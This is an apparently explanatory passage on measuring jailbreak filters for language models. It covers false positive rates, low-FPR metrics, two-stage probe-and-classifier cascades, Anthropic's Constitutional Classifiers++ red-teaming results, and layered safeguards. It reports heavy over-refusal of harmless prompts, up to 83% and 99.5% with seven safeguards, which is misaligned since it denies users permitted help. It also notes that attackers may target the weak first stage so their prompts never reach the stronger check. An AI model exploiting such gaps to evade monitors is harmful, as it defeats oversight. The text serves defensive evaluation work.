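Yao and colleagues correct the threshold using a deliberately low estimate of the share of wrong labels. An estimate that is right on average will sometimes be too high, and the error rate could then exceed the limit.

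Conversely, removing every suspicious-looking prompt from the sample makes the measured FPR too low, because it removes both attacks and the hard negatives that the filter is most likely to flag. Cleaning the data with an automatic classifier that makes the same mistakes as the filter would be especially bad.

### Reading the flags and running the filter silently

A reviewer can measure the FPR by reading only the flagged prompts, but measuring the TPR requires a separate test. Attacks that the filter missed aren't false positives, and they are too few to noticeably change the number of benign prompts. Suppose a filter flags 120 of 200,000 prompts, and reviewers decide that 18 of the 120 are attacks. The other 102 give an FPR of 0.051%, with a 95% interval of about 0.041% to 0.061%. Without the review, the operator would have estimated 0.060%.

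Reviewers who know that the filter flagged a prompt may be more inclined to call it an attack. Hiding the scores and mixing in some unflagged prompts reduces this bias. It also helps to have reviewers label some prompts twice, to measure their consistency. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the only human annotator checked twice whether 124 model responses were harmful and gave the same answer both times for 115 of them. The annotator agreed less often with an automated judge, on 63 of 80 responses that the judge had labeled the same way in all five attempts. An operator who leaves the review to another language model should therefore check a sample of its decisions by hand.

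The most realistic test is to run the filter on live traffic and record its flags without acting on them, as Anthropic did for a month. A service with 10 million prompts a day would collect 192,000 in less than half an hour, but the test should last at least a week, since people may ask different things at night or at weekends. The existing safeguards need to stay on during the test, because the new filter isn't blocking anything.

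A silent run gives an upper limit on the FPR even before anyone reviews the flagged prompts. If the filter flags 0.05% of all traffic and attacks are rare, the FPR on that traffic is at most about 0.05%, apart from sampling error. Once the filter starts refusing prompts, the traffic may change because benign users reword their requests and try again.

### Measures that focus on low false positive rates

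A report on a filter should include at least one measure of performance at low FPRs, where AUC is a poor guide. The simplest is the TPR at a fixed FPR. The tester sets the threshold to flag, for example, 1% of the benign prompts and reports the share of attacks that score above it.

This measure can reverse a ranking based on AUC. Tehabsim and colleagues compared detectors on twelve kinds of jailbreak. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts. On Llama 3, it had an average AUC of 0.962, against 0.938 for a linear probe. But with thresholds set for an FPR of 1%, MTK caught an average of 17.4% of attacks and the probe caught 41.6%. No other detector of this type caught more on any of the four models they tested.

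This measure is limited because it describes only one point on the ROC curve. Tehabsim and colleagues found that on Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of one kind of attack at an FPR of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. The AUC for these attacks was 0.942, so the textbook model would predict a TPR of about 73% at an FPR of 5.4%. The prompts all made the same request and differed mainly in a string of characters at the end, so their scores were probably bunched just below the first threshold.

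Partial AUC instead measures the area under the ROC curve across a range of FPRs. Testers often divide this area by the width of the range to get the average TPR. In the earlier example of twenty prompts, the filter's curve has a TPR of 30% for FPRs from 0% to 10% and 60% for FPRs from 10% to 20%. The area up to 20% is 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09, and dividing by 0.2 gives a scaled partial AUC of 0.45. Some authors scale the area differently, so the figure is hard to interpret without the range and the scaling method.

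Over a range from 0.1% to 10%, about 91% of an ordinary partial AUC comes from FPRs above 1%. Log-scale AUC corrects this by plotting the FPR on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold change has the same width. For the same range,

log-scale AUC = ½ × area under the TPR curve from log₁₀(FPR) = −3 to −1

The range covers two tenfold steps, so the factor of ½ turns the area into an average. Half of the weight now falls between 0.1% and 1%. A perfect filter scores 1 and a random one about 0.02. The three filters discussed earlier, whose attack curves have different widths, all had an AUC of 0.983, but their log-scale AUCs are about 0.54, 0.74 and 0.88.

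### A large gain behind a small change in AUC

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, April 2026) studies streaming probes, which monitor a conversation as the model writes its answer. With earlier training methods, a few high-scoring stretches of text could determine the result, so an alarming biological term could set off the probe in a harmless discussion. The new method averages the eight highest-scoring stretches of 16 tokens and also trains the probe to give steadier scores within benign conversations.

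They compared it with the method of Cunningham and colleagues on two sets of conversations about biology, using Llama 3.1 8B. The average AUC rose only slightly, from 97.40% to 98.21%, but the log-scale AUC rose from 65.35% to 82.15%, and the TPR at an FPR of 1% improved by 35.55%.

The 35.55% is most likely a difference in percentage points. He and colleagues report a 16.80% gain in log-scale AUC, which is the difference between 82.15 and 65.35, while the relative increase would be about 26%. But their abstract says the TPR improves by 35.55% "relative to strong streaming baselines", which could mean a relative gain. If the older probe caught 50% of attacks, the new one would catch about 86% if the gain is in percentage points and 68% if it is relative. Either way, an improvement this large barely shows in the AUC.

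The averages also combine two test sets with very different results. The new probe's log-scale AUC was 96.00% when the benign examples were ordinary chats and 68.29% when they were conversations about biology. In the paper's examples of failures, most of the probes flagged people asking for advice on a video game in which players spread a disease.

Using a log-scale AUC doesn't make up for a small benign sample. He et al. also report log-scale AUCs for chemistry, where one of the benign sets has only 50 prompts. With that set, the lowest measurable nonzero FPR is 2%. The range from 0.1% to 2% takes up about 65% of the logarithmic axis, so most of the result depends on the single highest-scoring benign prompt.

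### Checklist for reading a published claim

Suppose a developer announces that a filter catches 95% of attacks at an FPR of 0.1%. A reader can check five things:

1. Which benign prompts did the developer use? They should resemble the traffic of the service in question. The report should give a separate rate for hard negatives and explain who decided that the prompts were benign.
2. How many were there? Multiplying the number of prompts by the claimed FPR gives the number of flags behind the claim. With 2,000 prompts, an FPR of 0.1% means two flags, and the true rate could be about three times as high.
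3. Which attacks did the filter catch? A high average can include a kind of attack that almost always gets through, so there should be a TPR for each kind. The reader should also check whether attackers could adapt to the filter and whether similar attacks were in the training data.
4. Is the 0.1% a target or a measurement? It should come from prompts that the developer didn't use to set the threshold. The report should also state whether the rate is per prompt or per conversation.
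5. What is the interval? If the report gives none, the reader can estimate one from the number of flags k. For ten or more flags, the margin is roughly 2√k flags either way, so 40 flags could reasonably have been anything from 27 to 53. For no flags, the upper bound is 3/n. If the developer also set the threshold on a small sample, a retrained filter could end up with a noticeably different rate.

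## Sending flagged prompts to a second check instead of refusing them

A probe that flags 5.5% of benign prompts would be unusable if every flag led to a refusal, because a service with 10 million prompts a day would refuse about 550,000 benign ones. But if a flag only sends the prompt to a slower, more accurate classifier, most users whose benign prompts are flagged will notice a short delay at worst. The operator can then set the probe's threshold low enough to catch nearly every attack and rely on the second classifier to clear the benign prompts.

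### The arithmetic of two stages

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and the probe catches 99% of attacks and flags 5.5% of benign prompts. The operator wants to refuse at most 0.05% of all prompts, or 5,000 a day.

| | Attacks per day | Benign prompts per day |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Escalated by the probe | 990 | 550,000 |
| Refused by the second stage | 940 | 4,060 |

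By Bayes' rule, the share of attacks rises from one in 10,000 in all traffic to about one in 560 among the escalated prompts. The second stage may flag 5,000 of these 551,000 prompts, or about 0.9%. If it catches 95% of the attacks it receives, as assumed in the last row, it refuses about four benign prompts for each attack.

The rates of the two stages multiply:

overall TPR = probe's TPR × second stage's TPR on escalated attacks

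overall FPR = probe's FPR × second stage's FPR on escalated benign prompts

Here the overall TPR is 99% × 95%, or 94%, and the overall FPR is 5.5% × 0.74%, or 0.041%. The probe has a d′ of 3.9. Used alone, with its threshold raised until it refused 5,000 prompts a day, it would catch only about 72% of attacks.

The second stage needs a d′ of about 4.1 on the prompts it receives, which is hard to achieve because the probe has already removed the easy benign ones. Suppose the second classifier would flag 0.1% of all benign prompts on its own, or 10,000 a day. If its errors are unrelated to the probe's, it will flag 0.1% of the 550,000 escalated benign prompts, or 550. If the two classifiers make the same mistakes, all 10,000 of its false positives will be among the escalated prompts, and the probe will save computation but prevent no refusals. The operator therefore has to measure the second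 stage's FPR on escalated prompts.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for testing computer security, describes the same problem in terms of likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio of a flag is its TPR divided by its FPR, which is 18 for the probe and about 128 for the second stage. The odds that a prompt is an attack start at 1 to 9,999. A flag from the probe multiplies these odds by 18, to about 1 to 555, and a flag from the second stage then multiplies them by 128, to about 1 to 4. If the second stage merely repeats the probe's mistakes, its likelihood ratio falls to 1 and its flags add no information. *Agentic Security* warns that this tends to happen when both stages use the same family of model with different prompts. It recommends a second stage that comes from another provider, uses a different kind of evidence, or is rule-based.

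### What the first stage lets through

No second stage can recover an attack that the probe misses. In the example, ten attacks a day get past the probe, so the system can't catch more than 99% however good its second classifier is. A lower threshold reduces this loss but sends more prompts to the second stage. For the same probe, the textbook model gives:

| Benign prompts escalated | Second checks per day | Attacks per day that never reach the second stage |
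|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11,000 | 202 |
| 1% | 101,000 | 55 |
| 5.5% | 551,000 | 10 |
| 10% | 1,001,000 | 4 |
| 20% | 2,001,000 | 1 |

The loss is larger for attacks that the probe detects poorly. The selected Gemini probe caught 58% of attacks rewritten as stories at a threshold that flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts. Under the textbook model, lowering the threshold until the probe flagged 5.5% of ordinary prompts would raise the share of these attacks caught to about 85%. Even a perfect second classifier would miss the other 15%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers may concentrate on the first stage, since a prompt that the weak classifier misses never reaches the strong one.

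The first stage doesn't have to recognise harm precisely. According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5 began with a fast classifier that checked only whether the text was related to biology. Refusing every prompt it flagged would block every biology student, but sending them to a second classifier affects those students little if the second classifier is accurate on biology.

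Two stages cost much less to run than a strong classifier on all traffic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost as

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of harmless prompts that reach the second stage. If the second classifier costs 25% as much to run as the guarded model and f is 5.5%, it adds about 1.4% to the cost of running the model. In their tests on prompts about biological weapons, the best first stages cut the cost of classification more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance. Some two-stage systems even did slightly better than the strong classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this happened because the first stage removed many prompts that the strong classifier would have wrongly flagged, and few of the attacks that it would have caught.

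A second check also takes time, and the system must hold back any harmful text in the meantime. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault in an earlier Anthropic system that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after a classifier flagged the answer. One tester's report looked like a complete jailbreak until the researchers found the fault.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

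The best-documented example of this design is the system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published in January 2026. They built it in steps, starting with a single classifier that reads prompts and responses together. They then added a first check by a language model about a third of the classifier's size, which passed on about 10% of traffic to the classifier. Because the smaller model read all the traffic, it accounted for about 77% of the system's computation.

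The final version replaces this smaller model with a linear probe on the activations of the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe uses almost no compute, and the second classifier runs on 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%. Total compute therefore falls from about 0.43 times that of running the second classifier on everything (a third for the first model plus a tenth for the second) to about 0.055 times. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction. The final version uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single classifier from the first step. Anthropic estimates that, if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic, the system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the guarded model.

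The second classifier is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the task, and it doesn't decide alone. The system combines its score with the probe's:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's and the classifier's scores are both raw, before any conversion to a range from 0 to 1. A benign exchange that the probe flagged can still pass if the classifier gives it a low enough score.

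During the silent run on live traffic, from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the final decision cleared about 99% of the 5.5% that the probe had escalated, which left 0.05% to refuse. The published results for the four systems are:

| System | Relative computation | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts by testers | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
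| One classifier for both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system refused about a third more traffic than the two before it but used much less computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had set the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chats, and used the same rate to set the larger classifier in the third. On live traffic, all the systems refused less than 0.1%, and the rates of the first two differed by a factor of nearly two. A threshold set on public chats therefore only roughly predicted the refusal rate on the company's own service.

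Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one serious jailbreak, and none that answered all eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. That is about one serious jailbreak in 200,000 attempts, the lowest rate of the four systems, but a count of one is weak evidence of an improvement. If the final system were as vulnerable as the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and testers would find at most one about 12% of the time. At the third system's rate, they would find at most one about 48% of the time.

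The researchers also changed the tests for the last two systems, replacing four of the eight questions, altering the rewards and giving testers example questions with their grading criteria. Experts outside the reward programme found jailbreaks that got the third system to answer every question, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The results support the claim that the final system is hard to break, but they can't be used to rank it reliably against the others.

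The probe monitors the whole exchange as the model writes, so none of these figures describes a filter that reads only prompts. The 5.5% and 0.05% in the two-stage example above come from this system, to make the proportions realistic, but the example's TPRs and base rate are assumptions.

### Why 0.38% and 0.073% are different measurements

Anthropic describes the new system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from its original classifiers. The baseline for that comparison is the 0.38% that Sharma, Tong and colleagues had published a year earlier. The drop is only 32% from the 0.073% listed for the older design in the table above.

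Sharma and colleagues compared how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused with and without the classifiers on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. The classifiers increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points from sampling error alone. The classifiers screened only for chemical weapons.

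The 0.073% is the share of live queries that a later version of the older design refused in its first week of use. That version also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, guarded a different model and had different thresholds. The 0.38% is a share of conversations, not queries. If each conversation contained five queries and refusals were independent, 0.38% of conversations would correspond to about 0.076% of queries. The difference in units could therefore explain the whole gap, although neither paper gives the figures needed to check this.

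The subjects the classifiers cover and the thresholds they use can change the refusal rate even more. Sharma and colleagues report that the same methods refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic when the classifiers covered all four kinds of weapon. A prototype built for maximum robustness refused about 44%. The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the system flagged, including any real attacks, although Anthropic calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries".

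### Averaging two scores

Combining the probe's score with the classifier's can separate attacks from benign prompts better than either score alone, and the textbook model predicts how much better. If both scores are scaled to have a benign mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within each class, the mean score for attacks is d₁ on the probe and d₂ on the classifier. The correlation between the two scores within each class is ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if their errors are identical.

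Add the two scores together. The means of the two classes are now d₁ + d₂ apart. The variance of the sum is 1 + 1 + 2ρ, so its standard deviation is √(2(1 + ρ)). Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives

d′ = (d₁ + d₂) / √(2(1 + ρ))

Averaging instead of adding halves both the distance and the standard deviation, so d′ stays the same. For two classifiers that each have a d′ of 3:

| Correlation ρ | d′ of the average | FPR to catch 95% | Attacks caught at 0.1% FPR |
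|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 0.47% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.4% | 65% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 6.5% | 53% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 8.8% | 46% |

When the two classifiers' errors are unrelated, a benign prompt rarely gets a very high score from both, so averaging moves the scores of most false alarms back towards the middle. Most of that benefit is lost when the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

Averaging two classifiers' scores equally can also reduce accuracy if one classifier is much weaker. Classifiers with d′ values of 3 and 2 have a combined d′ of 3.5 if their errors are uncorrelated, but only 2.9 if the correlation is 0.5, which is worse than using the better classifier alone. At that correlation, giving the better classifier 80% of the weight would raise the combined d′ to 3.06.

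The correlation has to be measured within each class, separately for attacks and benign prompts. Two good classifiers agree on most prompts because both give attacks high scores. In a test set that is half attacks, two classifiers with a d′ of 3 and unrelated errors would have an overall correlation of about 0.69. Someone who put that number into the formula would wrongly conclude that averaging was hardly worthwhile.

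Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured how similarly their classifiers ranked jailbreak attempts. The probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku-based classifier's than the rankings of two separate language-model classifiers agreed with each other, even though all three learned from similar data. The most likely reason is that activations contain information that a separate model reading the text doesn't recover. On about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier let through fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining the two language-model classifiers helped much less, although it used more compute.

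The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges that they used to test it, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. Equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier, so the effect is probably small. But the correlations cover only jailbreak attempts. The number of benign prompts that the combined score flags depends on the correlation on benign prompts, which could be different.

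### Sending only the uncertain cases

A probe can also refuse the clearest attacks itself. Kramár and colleagues gave their Gemini system two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, the probe flags those above the upper one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the rest. This saves computation on blatant attacks, but any benign prompt that scores above the upper threshold is flagged without a second check.

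Kramár and colleagues found that when the probe deferred 8% of prompts to Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either part alone. The probe's error was 2.64% and Flash's was 2.04% on their measure, which gives the most weight to false positives on ordinary prompts. They also report that a cascade can outperform Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. That figure probably comes from a cascade that defers fewer prompts, since sending 8% of average-length prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them.

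Deferring more prompts past the best point increased the error, so a larger model's verdict isn't always better. Flash wrongly flagged about twice as many hard negatives as the probe, so an operator who sent it mainly those prompts might get more refusals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more expensive model, did worse than Flash as the second stage at every cost. The exact ranking is uncertain because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and because the researchers plotted these results by trying many thresholds on the test data.

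McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested a similar design on a different task. They looked for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice, whether or not the user meant harm. At an FPR of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language model caught 55%. They concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models were good enough to act alone where mistakes affect users directly. At FPRs of 20% to 40%, the probes caught far more, which makes them suitable as a first stage.

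Their system ranked all conversations by probe score, sent those closest to the middle of the ranking to a language model and averaged the two scores. When the second stage was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, checking 40% of conversations gave the same AUC as checking all of them with that model. Across the models that beat the probe alone, this approach typically reduced the number of conversations to check by a factor of two to three. Even a 1-billion-parameter model that did worse than the probe improved the result, as the averaging formula predicts when errors are sufficiently unrelated. No combination beat the best result from the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

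A jailbreak filter should choose prompts for a second check by their scores, starting well above the benign average, rather than take them from the middle of the ranking. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the middle of the ranking lay between the two classes, where the probe was least certain. If only one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the middle of the ranking consists of ordinary benign prompts. With a d′ of 3, the central 40% of prompts would contain fewer than 1% of the attacks.

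In a summary of their work, McKenzie and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples from the target data raised the probe's average AUC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97. A two-stage filter produces such examples as it runs if someone checks the second stage's decisions. But they come only from prompts the probe escalated, so retraining on them alone gives the probe no examples of the attacks it misses.

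### Safeguards that each refuse alone

Adding a second classifier reduces the number of benign prompts refused if both classifiers must flag a prompt, but increases it if either can refuse by itself. Suppose two classifiers each catch 90% of attacks and flag 1% of benign prompts, and their errors are independent. If the service refuses only when both flag a prompt, it catches 81% of attacks and refuses 0.01% of benign prompts. If it refuses when either does, it catches 99% of attacks but refuses almost 2% of benign prompts.

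In August 2026, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested seven safeguards of the second kind on Vicuna 7B, any of which could stop an answer. They were a filter for improbable text, a detector of odd token strings, two probes, a separate language model that classified prompts and responses, a system prompt that encouraged refusals, and a method that scrambled some characters in several copies of the prompt and took a vote on the answers.

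The benign prompts were the harmless counterparts described earlier and a sample from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Most services would see far lower rates.

| | 100 harmless counterparts | 400 OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model with no safeguards | 8% | 16% |
| Refused by at least one safeguard, tested separately | 60% | 90% |
| Predicted if refusals were unrelated | 81% | 97% |
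| Measured with all seven running together | 83% | 99.5% |

The safeguards tended to refuse the same prompts, which is why the 60% is lower than the 81%. Of the 100 counterparts, the assembled system refused another 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own, so an operator who tested each safeguard separately would have missed these refusals.

The extra refusals came from interactions between the safeguards. The system prompt changes how the model responds, and the voting method has the model answer altered copies of the prompt. Together they produced refusals that neither caused alone. The probes also read activations that the other safeguards had already changed. The operator has to measure the combined FPR of such a system by running all of it on benign prompts, because the rate can't be calculated from separate tests, even ones that record exactly which prompts each safeguard refuses.

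The language-model classifier alone cut the success rate of one type of optimised attack from 74% to 3%, while 26% of the harmless counterparts went unanswered. Adding the other six safeguards more than tripled the refusals of benign prompts. The attack then succeeded about 2% of the time, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.
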